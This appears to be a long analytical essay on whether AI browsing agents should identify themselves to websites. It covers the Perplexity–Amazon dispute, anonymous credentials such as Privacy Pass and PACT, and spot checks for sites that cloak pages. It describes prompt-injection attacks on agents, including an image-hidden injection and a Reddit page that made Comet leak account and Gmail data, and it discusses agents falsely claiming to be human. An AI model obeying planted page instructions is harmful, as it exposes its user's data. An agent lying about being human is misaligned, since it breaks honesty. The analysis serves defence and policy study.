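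His account also suggests a reason for agents to declare who they are. If a site removes information because it distrusts unknown bots, an agent from a vendor it trusts may receive a more complete page by signing. But signing doesn't help with the hotel that hides its cancellation fee, because the hotel isn't acting out of distrust. It gains more by deceiving a popular agent, since more guests will book based on what that agent tells them.

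## The case for agents appearing as ordinary browsers

If signatures help a dishonest hotel choose which agents to deceive, an agent could protect its user by not sending one. Its requests to the hotel's site would look like an ordinary browser's, with nothing to show that software was making the choices. Supporters also argue, without assuming that sites are dishonest, that an agent is the user's own tool and doesn't have to identify itself, and that it can hide a shopper's identity from sellers who would use it against the shopper.

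### The user's own tool

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has argued most publicly that agents should be able to appear as ordinary browsers. Its browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can search a shop and place an order when the user asks. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself, and sued in November 2025 when Perplexity refused. "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," Perplexity replied, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. "User agent" is the web's technical term for a browser or any other program that acts for a user.

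Perplexity's lawyers developed the comparison in an April 2026 appeal brief, described by PPC Land (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer and sends substantially the same user-agent string as Edge, Brave and Opera, which share their underlying code with Chrome. The lawyers argue that Perplexity doesn't visit Amazon when someone shops there with Comet, just as Apple doesn't when someone shops there with Safari. In August 2026, an appeals court accepted that, under the federal anti-hacking law, the user was the one accessing Amazon, though The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* stresses that the ruling gives agents no broad immunity.

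Eric Rescorla, one of the engineers who objected to the Web Bot Auth documents in Montreal, reaches a similar view in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*. Browsers have long let people block adverts, translate pages and change the typography without asking the site. Rescorla thinks an agent does the same kind of thing when it ignores sponsored products and ranks the rest by the user's wishes. If Amazon's terms can oblige agents to identify themselves, he argues, another site's terms could oblige browsers with ad blockers to do the same. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) warns that Amazon's reading of the law would also let sites forbid screen readers and password managers.

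The history of the user-agent string also supports this case. Sites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers include their rivals' names in their own strings. Chrome's string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", and the browser Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string. The HTTP specification discourages this practice, but Comet's string is unremarkable by industry standards.

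### Where the comparison is weaker

The argument fits a browser agent on the user's device best, because the user's browser requests the page and the vendor sees only what the browser passes on. With a fetcher, the vendor's server requests the page. Perplexity made the same argument for its fetchers in August 2025, after Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused it of disguising them. According to Contrary Research, Perplexity replied that user-driven agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific". But the vendor can keep what it fetched. Chen and colleagues found that three other vendors answered one user's question from a copy fetched for another, whereas no browser uses the pages its user opens to answer someone else's question.

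Even when the requests come from the user's device, the user may not be directing them. Rescorla points out in Educated Guesswork that a vendor could instruct the browser to visit sites the user never asked for. He doesn't accuse Perplexity of this, but a website has no way to rule it out.

Amazon instead compares agents to food-delivery apps and online travel agencies. It told Engadget that these services operate openly with the restaurants and airlines they buy from, and that agents have the same obligation. The comparison fits a company that places orders for its customers quite well, but it fits a program on the customer's laptop less well. Comet has features of both, because it runs on the laptop but depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

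A vendor can also defend a user's right to read a page while openly identifying its agent. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a user asked for the page, but Google publishes the IP ranges they use. The case for concealment therefore also depends on the premise that sites will treat users worse once they recognise the agent. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's lawyers make this claim about Amazon, arguing that it wanted the assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it and make customers look at adverts, which earned Amazon $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

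### Denying a dishonest site its target

A site can target agents with an altered page only if it can distinguish them from human visitors. In *A Whole New World*, Shaked Zychlinski of the software security company JFrog therefore recommends that agents vary their browser fingerprints to blend in with human traffic. He also notes that OpenAI and others make their agents easier to detect by publishing how to recognise them.

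An agent's disguise doesn't have to be perfect to protect it from the attack that Zychlinski describes, because the site sends its harmless page to any visitor it can't identify.

Suppose the hotel expects to gain €20 each time it hides the cancellation fee from an agent, and to lose €180 each time it hides the fee from a person, who may save the page, demand the €150 back and write a bad review. If the hotel thinks a visitor is an agent with probability *p*, hiding the fee pays only when 20*p* is greater than 180(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 90%. A valid signature from a known vendor puts *p* close to 100%. An undeclared agent is safe as long as the hotel is less than 90% sure, so even a mediocre disguise would help it.

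This calculation depends on the site being harmed when people see the altered page. Some prompt injections don't harm the site in this way, because people can't see them. Rescorla describes one that researchers hid in an image, where it looked like noise. A site can send such an image to everyone. On a booking platform, a hotel owner can attack agents without recognising them, because the platform shows every visitor the same description, written by the owner.

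Zychlinski also recommends defences that work even when the site knows it is dealing with an agent, such as removing hidden elements from pages before the model reads them and separating the model that makes plans from the one that handles untrusted content. These protect against planted instructions but not against a missing cancellation fee, because the page contains nothing suspicious to remove. Disguising the agent is more useful against that kind of deception, provided the agent can pass for a person.

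Websites have their own security argument for identifying agents. Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that evading identification interferes with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. An attacker who takes control of a customer's agent could order goods or post fake reviews from the customer's account. Researchers at Brave showed that a Reddit page could make Comet hand over the user's Perplexity account and email from their Gmail. If a shop knew an agent was in control, it could ask the customer to confirm a large order another way.

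Rescorla answers that ordinary browsers have security flaws too, and asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that are slow to fix them. The comparison is imperfect because browser makers can usually fix a flaw once they find it, whereas Rescorla himself writes that nobody entirely knows how to defend against prompt injection.

### Keeping the shopper's identity from the seller

*Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an agent that shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker. The seller can't connect the purchase to a person or to anything else that person has bought, so it lacks the data to charge more in some postcodes or to steer customers to different products by inferred race or age.

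Even if a seller deletes race or age from its records, a model can often infer them from location or spending. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an agent can withhold those clues too. They concede that this works only if the agent is a "genuine shell". A device fingerprint, payment data, a delivery address or a link between two visits could identify the user. Anonymity would also be hard to maintain at a hotel that asks for identification at check-in, although the guest has already secured the price by then.

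They also admit that the same anonymity removes the evidence of discrimination. In American law, a customer who claims unequal treatment has to show that the seller treated a similar customer from outside the protected group better. A claim that a neutral rule harms one group more than others requires figures on how the rule affects each group. If every customer is an anonymous agent, the seller's records contain neither kind of evidence. Courts also dismiss complaints that lack specific facts, so the case may end before a court orders the seller to hand over its records.

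Even a seller that can't tell its customers apart, and so can't single any of them out, can set a rule that harms one group more than others. If a hotel refuses prepaid cards, it turns away people who can't get a credit card, whether or not they use an agent, and this may affect one ethnic group much more than another. An agent that only partly passes as an ordinary browser could be worse still, if it left the seller enough clues to discriminate and the customer too few records to prove it.

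Researchers can recover some of the evidence by creating test customers. EFF cites a study that used automated browsers to send booking inquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. Such tests can show how a seller treats people it can still identify. Mukherjee and Chang expect discrimination to concentrate on these people, because wealthy and technically skilled people will get capable agents first. They suggest that governments provide or subsidise anonymous agents, or require large providers to offer them free.

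### Hiding the user or hiding the agent

Mukherjee and Chang's agent hides both the shopper's identity and the fact that an agent is doing the shopping. An agent can hide one without the other.

When ChatGPT agent visited a test page belonging to the programmer Simon Willison, he recorded that its request contained Chrome's user-agent string and a signature naming chatgpt.com. The signature let him identify the agent as OpenAI's, but not the user who had sent it. HUMAN Security reports that OpenAI's Atlas browser looks the same to websites whether a person or the agent is controlling it, so a shop where the user has logged in can identify the customer but can't tell whether the customer or the agent is clicking.

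| | The site can recognise the agent | The site can't recognise the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The site knows the user** | A signed agent in the user's shop account | Comet or Atlas in the user's shop account, if the disguise works |
| **The site doesn't know the user** | ChatGPT agent reading a public page | Mukherjee and Chang's anonymous shopper |

The argument about discrimination depends on hiding the user's identity. Sending Chrome's user-agent string, as Comet does, doesn't make a customer who is logged in to Amazon anonymous, and a signed agent can keep its user anonymous if it doesn't log in.

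If a seller refuses agents, shoppers have to hide theirs, visit the site themselves or go elsewhere. Mukherjee and Chang think many retailers will refuse, because retailers profit from knowing their customers. Hiding the agent can also matter when its name reveals something about the user. When Comet launched in July 2025, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it, so a shop that recognised it could have guessed that the visitor had money to spend.

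### The same appearance as a scraper

Honest agents that appear as ordinary browsers are hard to distinguish from hostile bots that do the same. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, describes "masked web agents" that developers run at scale in rented cloud browsers and publishers can't distinguish from people. A hotel that receives a hundred such visits can't tell whether a hundred guests have sent their agents or one competitor is copying its prices.

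Perplexity told Cloudflare that anyone who can't tell "a helpful digital assistant from a malicious scraper" shouldn't decide which traffic is legitimate. The complaint is odd because Perplexity withholds the easiest way to tell them apart. Supporters argue more convincingly that a guest's agent opens a few pages, while a scraper may open thousands. However, a scraper can spread its requests over many addresses so that they seem to come from different guests.

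### More checks on people

Sites that can't tell agents from people may test every visitor. Mukherjee and Chang expect retailers to try puzzles designed to defeat automation, or to demand proof of human identity before a purchase. Much of that burden would fall on people who don't use agents, and those who wanted to shop anonymously would no longer be able to.

Rescorla warns against attestation, in which a device proves to a website what software it is running. Sites could use it to turn away any browser they didn't approve of. If disguised agents drove sites to adopt attestation, they would help end the freedom that the user's-tool argument defends. Supporters can reply that hostile bots already give sites a reason to screen people, and would still do so even if every honest agent signed its requests. Nobody knows how much extra screening disguised honest agents would cause.

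Mukherjee and Chang accept that US law currently lets retailers refuse agents, but argue that refusing them restores the seller's ability to discriminate, and that lawmakers should consider it as a civil rights question. To deal with abuse, they suggest that agent providers keep records and release them only on a judge's order.

### Whether the disguise is a lie

Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon alleges in its complaint that Comet covertly poses as a human customer. Perplexity answers that the conditions bind Amazon's users, not Perplexity, and PPC Land reports that Amazon has acknowledged this. That may help Perplexity in court, but users did accept the conditions and may be breaking them without knowing it. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, also argues that users can't "pass along" their access to password-protected pages to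 a company the site has expressly refused.

Rescorla thinks that sending Chrome's user-agent string isn't false identification, because so many browsers do it. He is right about the string, which doesn't indicate whether a person is at the keyboard. But an agent that confirms it is human when a site asks is giving a false answer to a direct question. Rescorla accepts that agents may do this and considers it part of the reason to use one. However, a right to choose one's own software doesn't obviously include a right to have it answer falsely.

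A vendor could adopt a narrower policy, in which its agent doesn't volunteer that it is an agent but hands control back to the user whenever a site asks for a human. The agent would avoid lying about being human, and sites that sort visitors by their requests would still get no signature from it. The dishonest hotel could get around this policy by asking every visitor to confirm that they are human.

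## Credentials that prove legitimacy without naming the agent's maker

An AI agent could also use an anonymous credential to prove that it is legitimate without revealing which company made it. An issuer checks the agent or its operator and grants the credential. A hotel might learn from the credential that the agent's operator had passed the issuer's checks and that the agent could make at most 100 requests an hour, but not whether the agent came from OpenAI or a start-up.

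### What a site needs to know

Mozilla's *PACT* proposal (2026) starts from the claim that bots do harm because they can operate beyond human scale. If a site could limit how much each visitor does, it wouldn't need to know who the visitor was.

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply this idea to agents and other bots. An operator registers with an "anchor", which might check that it is a real company or charge it $100. The site learns only that a client approved by this anchor is visiting. It can't use the credential to turn away one company's agents while admitting a rival's, or to link two visits by the same agent. The proposal is an early draft that has had little security analysis.

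The argument works well for overloaded servers, but sites also want identification for other reasons. Rescorla and Barnes concede that their design can't support audits of a bot's behaviour, generally can't support lists of allowed and banned operators, and makes some attacks, such as trying stolen passwords, harder to spot. After a break-in, a hotel could use a signature in its log to identify at least the browsing platform. With an anonymous credential, it would have to ask a cloud provider who was using an IP address.

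### How a blind token works

The best-established anonymous credential for the web is Privacy Pass. Researchers developed it in 2018 to spare users of Tor, a network that hides their IP addresses, from repeatedly solving Cloudflare's puzzles. The current system, described in IETF RFCs 9576 to 9578, has four roles: the client, the site, an attester that checks the client, and an issuer that signs the client's tokens. For AI agents, Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes that the agent's vendor act as attester, since the vendor already knows its users and can limit how many tokens each one gets.

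Suppose a user's agent wants to read the hotel's page of rooms:

1. The agent picks a long random number and blinds it, which means combining it with a second random number that it keeps secret.
2. The vendor confirms that the user is within their limit, and the issuer signs the blinded number.
3. The agent removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature are the token.
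4. The hotel's server asks for a token from an issuer it trusts, and the agent sends one with its request.
5. The server checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has spent the same number there before.

The blinding relies on a property of RSA, a common signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. To blind the number *m*, the agent picks a secret *r* and sends the remainder when *m* × *r*^*e* is divided by *n*. The issuer signs by raising this to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r*. The agent then divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, the issuer's signature on *m*, although the issuer never saw *m*.

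With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, an agent that picks *m* = 5 and *r* = 2 computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the issuer 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The agent divides by 2 and gets 14. To check the token, the hotel cubes 14 to get 2,744 and confirms that the remainder is 5, which matches *m*. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the hotel has seen 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't match the two pairs, because a different *r* would have turned a different token into the same 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble *m* before signing it.

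A dishonest hotel could refuse the agent's request and spend the agent's token at another site. To prevent this, the agent can build a site's name into the token before blinding it. The primer *Anonymous credentials* (2026) gives the example of a token valid only at nyt.com on one particular day. The issuer sees neither the site nor the date.

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, specifies one type of token that any site can check with the issuer's public key, and another that can only be checked with the issuer's private key. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day across its network, mostly for relays that hide people's IP addresses. Apple uses the system for its Private Relay, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. But Mozilla points out that these deployments work partly because a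 few parties agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them. An AI agent may visit any site on the web, including sites that have no such agreement.

### Adding limits and revocation

A basic token works only once, so an agent that makes 1,000 requests needs 1,000 tokens. The issuer can't cancel them individually if the agent misbehaves. The agent also can't safely use one token at two sites, because the sites could compare token numbers and learn that the same agent had visited both.

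Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let an agent contact the issuer less often. The agent gets one credential and derives up to a fixed number of single-use tokens from it for each site. Tokens for different sites don't match, and the agent can send several at once. In the version that Rescorla and Barnes used in April 2026, a site could link any requests that went over the limit. Cloudflare measured 1.35 milliseconds of server time to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses, against 2.69 milliseconds for a single RSA token. Checking each use takes longer with ARC, at 0.74 milliseconds against 0.04 for RSA.

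Unlike ARC, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) can stop an agent that misbehaves before it reaches the limit, because the credential contains a balance that the site adjusts after each request. The agent shows that its balance is high enough with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves a statement is true without revealing anything else, including the balance itself. The site then returns a new credential with a lower balance.

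Suppose an agent starts with 100 credits, and the hotel deducts one for each page and 20 for each failed login. Five failed logins use up the balance, although the hotel never learns that they all came from the same agent. If the hotel is sure that a request is an attack, it can keep the credential and return nothing. Unlike Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, ACT works even if the user has no account at the hotel.

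With ACT, an agent has to wait for its new credential before making another request. Cloudflare therefore suggests combining ACT with ARC. An agent would use ARC once at each site to get a separate ACT balance there, so a slow response from one hotel wouldn't delay its visit to another.

Both systems currently require whoever checks a credential to hold the issuer's private key, so a credential issued by Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Versions that any site could check are possible but take more computing time.

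Neither system is a finished standard. By April 2026, the IETF's Privacy Pass group had adopted ARC as a working draft. Rescorla and Barnes had built their first version on ARC, but in July they switched to a design that uses ACT. *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow* (Meunier, 2026) proposes a way for sites to send back the updated credential, but it is an individual draft that the IETF hasn't adopted. Cloudflare has published a demonstration of ACT that includes an agent spending vouchers at a pizzeria.

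### How the vendor's name leaks back

A site has to know whose key to check, so a basic token reveals its issuer. If OpenAI ran an issuer only for its own agents, each token would identify OpenAI as clearly as a signature does. Several vendors would have to share an issuer to keep a token from revealing which of them made the agent.

A credential from a shared issuer can still reveal the agent's vendor. The IETF's *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026) describes tokens that carry extra information visible to the site, and a field for the vendor's name or product would identify the vendor. An issuer could also secretly use a different key for each vendor. Agents can guard against this by accepting only a key that the issuer publishes for everyone.

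The rest of the request may reveal more about an agent than the token does. A fetcher that connects from its vendor's published IP addresses is easy to identify, and a browser fingerprint may identify an agent whose address doesn't. Cloudflare acknowledges that a token can't prevent a site from linking visits through addresses, cookies, accounts or timing.

Even a perfect token hides a vendor only among the vendors that use the same issuer. These vendors form its anonymity set, the group that a website can't tell apart. Suppose five vendors share an issuer and send 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent of the traffic. A hotel that always guesses the largest vendor is right 60% of the time, compared with 20% if all five sent equal traffic.

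This matters if the hotel has written a prompt injection that works only on the largest vendor's model. The hotel can send the injection to every visitor with a token and reach that model in three visits out of five. A vendor with 5% of the traffic is much better protected, because an injection written for its model would reach it in only one visit in 20.

A small additional clue can remove most of that protection. Suppose an unusual list of fonts appears in 90% of one small vendor's requests and in 5% of everyone else's. When the hotel sees those fonts, the chance that the request came from the small vendor rises from 5% to about 49%. So a vendor can't judge how anonymous its agents are by counting the companies that share its issuer.

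### Hiding the issuer

Requiring every vendor to use the same issuer would give that issuer a lot of power. Issuer hiding avoids this by having the agent use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its credential came from one of the issuers on the site's list, without showing which. These proofs can be slow, so Rescorla and Barnes have the agent make one on its first visit and exchange it for a credential that is faster to use afterwards.

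If each of the five vendors ran its own issuer, issuer hiding would leave the hotel with the same 60% guess instead of certainty about which vendor made the agent. Hiding the issuer wouldn't change the vendors' shares of requests, so lowering the 60% figure would require a list that also includes issuers whose credentials other clients use. If those clients sent as many requests as the five vendors combined, the largest vendor's share would fall to 30%.

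A site could try to find out who issued an agent's credential by changing its list of accepted issuers. It might first ask for a credential from issuer A or B, then ask the same agent for one from A alone. An agent that answered both requests would reveal that it had a credential from A. Rescorla and Barnes suggest systems that let clients check whether everyone is getting the same keys, which may help detect this.

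Hiding the issuer also makes it harder for a site to decide whom to trust. If one issuer approves spammers, the site sees more spam but can't tell which issuer is responsible. Mozilla proposes that clients send encrypted reports of which issuer they used. Several servers would combine these into a score for each issuer without reading any single report. Without good scores, Mozilla expects sites to stick to a few well-known issuers. Sites also have to give every new visitor the same initial access, so in practice they can give no more than they would allow the least trustworthy issuer's clients.

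### A credential that only agents carry

None of this helps against the hotel that hides its cancellation fee, because the hotel doesn't care which company made the agent. In the earlier calculation, hiding the fee was profitable whenever the hotel was more than 90% sure that its visitor was an agent. If only agents carry a credential, presenting one makes the hotel nearly certain of this, just as a signature would.

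Rescorla and Barnes list serving separate content to bots and humans among the uses their design supports, and say that the design isn't generally useful for serving different content to specific bots. An agent-only credential therefore protects against tricks written for one vendor's model and against sites that favour one vendor over another, but not against content aimed at all agents.

To keep a site from telling agents apart from people, both would have to present the same credential. The April version of the Rescorla and Barnes draft described compatible tokens for users and bots as the ideal, with different attesters and limits for each. But a site that can see the attester could still tell them apart, so people and agents would need to share attesters, or the credential would have to hide which attester approved the visitor.

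A shared credential can make hiding the fee unprofitable for the hotel. Suppose agents make 30% of the visits that use one. Hiding the fee gains the hotel €20 on each agent visit and loses €180 on each of the others, for an average loss of €120 a visit. The protection would disappear if agents made more than 90% of these visits, which could happen if sites rarely asked people for credentials. It would also fail if the hotel recognised the agent some other way.

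An agent with a shared credential wouldn't have to claim to be human. The credential would prove only that the visitor was within its limits, which is true of both people and well-behaved agents.

### PACT

Mozilla's proposal, Private Access Control Tokens, would let people and agents use the same system. Any website that has information about a user, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, could act as an anchor and give the user's browser anonymous endorsements. The browser would exchange an endorsement for an ACT-style credential at another site, which would learn only that an anchor on its list had approved the visitor. Good behaviour would raise the credential's balance and abuse would lower it.

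An agent could carry its user's credential, in which case the user would bear the consequences of its behaviour. Alternatively, the vendor could run its own anchor. Mozilla points out that sites would still choose which anchors to accept and so could decide how to treat agents. Sites could use that choice to separate some agents from people again. If the hotel accepted only anchors that approve people, an agent approved by its vendor would lack an acceptable credential and stand out. An agent carrying its user's credential would avoid this problem.

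Cloudflare announced PACT with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge in June 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). The underlying protocols were still individual IETF drafts in July, and they had at least one significant flaw. To stop a client from using an endorsement twice, the protocol uses a code for each time period, but one version of that code is the same at every site. Two sites could therefore match the codes and link a client's visits, unless the client used its endorsement at only one site per period.

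A blog post also titled *PACT* (2026) warns that the system would shut out visitors with no relationship to an issuer, including Tor users, archives, security researchers and users of alternative browsers. It also predicts that people will farm endorsements in bulk, and that sites will respond by demanding proof from approved hardware. Mozilla opposes such checks because they let manufacturers decide which devices and software can use the web. Under Mozilla's plan, someone without an endorsement could still solve a puzzle or create an account, as they do now.

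That fallback depends on sites continuing to offer it. Cloudflare, which is helping to build the system, accepts that sites could start demanding proof from visitors once there is a tool for providing it. It proposes to stop if people can no longer reach the web with a device and browser they built themselves. However, nobody would be obliged to enforce this test, and the companies applying it would have invested in the system.

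### The Clear Human Web

Subscriptions and phone numbers are imperfect anchors because an attacker can buy them for the same price as anyone else. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal, uses government identity instead. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet, with the first due by December 2026. Each wallet contains state-issued data that identifies one person.

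A user would show this data to an issuer once per period and receive a fixed number of blind-signed Privacy Pass tokens. Their browser would redeem one token to open a session at a site, which would learn which issuer had signed the token but nothing about the user. The user could also let a program redeem their tokens. A site could tell from the token that a person was vouching for the visitor, but not whether the visitor was a person or an agent. Agents would therefore be mixed in with human visitors, which is the protection an agent needs from the hotel.

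The number of tokens limits how much each user's agent can do. If a user gets 30 tokens, and the hotel allows 20-minute sessions at ten pages a minute, an agent could read at most 30 × 20 × 10 = 6,000 pages of its site. That is more than someone looking for a room is likely to need. The issuer can't make the number of tokens much smaller, because the same tokens have to cover every other site the user visits.

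For now, users can also get around the limit, because the issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and current wallets let users delete a pseudonym and make another. The wallets can't yet support Porcelli's preferred version, which would give each person one pseudonym per site, hide their identity even from the issuer, and eventually do without an issuer.

The proposal also has drawbacks that better wallets wouldn't fix. Anyone without an EU wallet couldn't enter, including residents of other countries and people without a suitable phone. A government could cut someone off by revoking their identity data, although tokens already in their browser would work until the end of the period. In the version that could be built first, a government that ran an issuer would also know who had collected tokens, though not where they used them. Since issuers may be national, a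 token could reveal the user's country, which a hotel might use to set prices.

Whoever maintained the list of trusted issuers would have power over the whole system. An issuer that signed tokens without checking anyone could admit unlimited bots until the list's maintainer removed it. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain the list. A site could keep its own, but a small hotel would probably adopt someone else's.

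People might also sell their tokens. Porcelli cites Idena, a system that tried to give each person one account by making everyone take a test at the same time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of its accounts, many of them by paying people for access. The Clear Human Web would limit how many tokens each person could sell, but sites couldn't tell a sold token from one that a person had given to their own agent.

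The system is also weak on accountability. A site that caught an agent guessing passwords could end its session, but it couldn't recognise the same user's next token or report the user to the issuer. The issuer could refuse a user more tokens, but it would never see how they had used the previous ones. Porcelli's planned pseudonyms would let the hotel ban a guest for the rest of the period without learning their name. They would also let it recognise that guest's visits during the period.

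Porcelli proposes that website owners also prove they are people. A hotel's owner could get an anonymous badge for the site, and the guest's browser would check it. The badge would show that a person had vouched for the hotel's domain, but it would not stop the owner from removing the cancellation fee from any page.

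## Declared agents backed by undeclared spot checks

The fourth position is to accept that a dishonest hotel can recognise a declared agent, and to try to make deceiving the agent unprofitable. The agent signs its requests as usual. Occasionally, its vendor or an independent auditor opens the same page in what looks like a person's browser and compares the two copies. If the cancellation fee is missing only from the agent's copy, the hotel faces a penalty, such as being removed from the agent's recommendations.

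The comparison comes too late to protect guests who have already booked, but it gives them the second copy they would need to prove the deception. It protects later guests only if the hotel fears getting caught.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose someone checks a share *q* of agents' visits to a site, and a check on an altered page exposes the alteration with probability *d*. Each time the site serves an altered page, it is exposed with probability *qd*, so it serves 1/(*qd*) altered pages on average, up to and including the one that exposes it.

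Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 1%, *d* is 50%, and the site gains $0.50 from each altered visit. On average, it makes 1/(0.01 × 0.5) = 200 altered visits until it is caught, gaining $100. A penalty that costs it more than $100 therefore makes altering pages unprofitable on average. The site still has a 37% chance of getting through 200 altered visits unnoticed, and a 5% chance of getting through 600.

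The necessary penalty grows with the gain. The hotel that expected to make €20 each time it hid its fee would collect €4,000 over 200 visits. It could gain more per visit if the vendor reuses pages, which Chen and colleagues found three vendors do. If one altered copy misleads five guests, the hotel makes €100 per visit, and the penalty has to exceed €20,000. Checking 10% of visits instead of 1% would lower that threshold to €2,000.

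Altering pages less often doesn't increase the total a site can expect to earn before it is caught. If it alters one visit in 20, it takes 20 times as long to reach 200 altered visits, but it also earns the money 20 times more slowly. At that rate, a small hotel with 500 agent visits a year would alter 25 of them and go eight years on average before being caught. Its owner might never hear of anyone getting caught, and so might not take the risk seriously.

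### False alarms and repeated checks

An auditor who punished every mismatch would punish many honest sites, because their pages also change between visits. In *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues tested how well software can tell cloaking from these ordinary differences. They fetched 94,946 pages three times with each of 11 browser and network set-ups, ranging from Google's own crawler to a phone on a mobile network. Their classifier caught 82% of the pages labelled as cloaked and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the legitimate ones.

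That error rate matters a great deal if few sites cheat. Suppose 100 sites out of 10,000 alter pages for agents. A checker this accurate would flag 82 of them and about 89 of the 9,900 honest sites, so more than half of the flagged sites would be honest.

The auditor can require several mismatches before acting, but a dishonest site can gain more in the meantime. The table continues the example with a gain of $0.50 per visit. An immediate repeat is a new pair of visits, one declared and one undeclared.

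| What triggers the penalty | Average altered visits first | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | 200 | $100 |
| Three mismatches, however far apart | 600 | $300 |
| One mismatch and two immediate repeats, if the site alters every visit | 800 | $400 |
| One mismatch and two immediate repeats, if the site alters one visit in 20 at random | 320,000 | $160,000 |

A site that alters its pages only one time in 20 is likely to escape detection if the auditor requires two immediate repeats to confirm a mismatch. Each repeat has only a 2.5% chance of catching the site (one in 20, times *d*), so both succeed once in 1,600 attempts. It would be better to count mismatches over months. A fixed limit of three would be unfair to frequently checked sites, however, since an honest site checked 1,000 times would produce about nine false alarms. The auditor should act only when a site's mismatch rate is clearly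 higher than that of honest sites, and a person should look at the pages first, because repeated checks can't clear a hotel whose plain-text converter accidentally drops the fee every time.

A ban also costs little if the site can reopen under another name. Suppose a fake shop can replace a barred domain and win back its agent traffic for $35. Under the one-mismatch rule, it gains $100 before each ban, so it clears $65 each time. If auditors checked 10% of visits to unfamiliar domains, it would gain only $10 before each ban, for a net loss of $25. If the ban applies to the business and not just the domain, the hotel is easier to deter because it can't easily change its building or guest reviews.

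### Making a fair comparison

The checker has to receive the same page that people do. If the hotel recognises the checker as a program, it can send the shortened page again, and the two copies will match. A poorly disguised checker therefore gives false reassurance, which corresponds to a low *d* in the model.

Invernizzi and colleagues obtained ten cloaking programs through underground forums, at prices from $167 to $13,188, and examined how they detect unwanted visitors. Three of the programs used a list of 54,166 search-engine and crawler addresses, which its seller updated twice a day and sold for $350 a year. Another list covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies. Two programs treated anyone who returned from the same address within 24 hours as a crawler. A checker would need many addresses and would have to keep changing them. Even then, its requests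 might reveal it, since *Whose Agent Are You?* found inconsistent headers in requests from agents that imitate browsers.

The check also has to follow a guest's route through the site. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking*, by Wang and Ma of Microsoft, describes spammers who sent harmless pages to anyone who opened an address directly, to fool investigators, and spam to people who clicked through from search results. Fees often appear several pages into a booking, where the site may refuse a checker access. *Beyond the Landing Page*, by Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), reports that sites refused a standard automated browser on 0.2% of landing pages but on 10.4% of the next five pages. A modified automation tool avoided most of these refusals.

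The declared and undeclared visits should be minutes apart and appear to come from the same place, because pages also vary with stock and the visitor's location. Some of the false alarms in *Cloak of Visibility* occurred because sites changed their pages between visits. Comparing the agent's answer with the current page would be even less reliable, since the vendor may answer from a day-old copy. The auditor needs the page the vendor fetched and the time it did so.

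Sites also run experiments. Suppose the hotel is testing two cancellation policies, each on a random half of its visitors. One declared visit and one undeclared visit will get different policies half the time. If the auditor makes four of each, all from fresh browsers, the chance that the declared visits all get one policy and the undeclared visits all get the other is 1 in 128. The auditor also needs to repeat visits to account for ordinary price variation.

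Finally, the auditor should compare only facts that could change a user's decision, such as prices, fees, cancellation terms and ratings, and should check for instructions aimed at software. A plain-text copy without adverts would then pass. This narrower comparison is also better at catching small changes. Invernizzi and colleagues concede that a site might evade their general method by adding only a button, and the missing fee is a change of about that size. A program that extracted the cancellation terms from both copies would detect the omission.

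The auditor has to discard failed visits before comparing anything. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) found that a sizeable share of apparently successful responses contained an empty shell, a bot challenge, a block page or only part of the content. An auditor who mistook a partial page for a complete one could accuse the hotel of hiding a fee that hadn't loaded.

Some attacks can be detected without comparing what declared and undeclared agents see. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski suggests decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to make them send data they shouldn't. A decoy can declare itself because it is meant to attract the attack, but it wouldn't notice if the site left out a fee.

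### What search engines have tried

Microsoft ran undeclared spot checks in 2007. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Reports That Issues With Their Live Search Cloaking Detection System* explains that an undeclared bot fetched pages so that Microsoft could compare them with the copies sent to its declared crawler, MSNbot. Microsoft warned that sites blocking the undeclared bot might disappear from its search results. It accepted that automated tools are poor at judging intent, so site owners who thought they had been treated unfairly could ask for a manual review.

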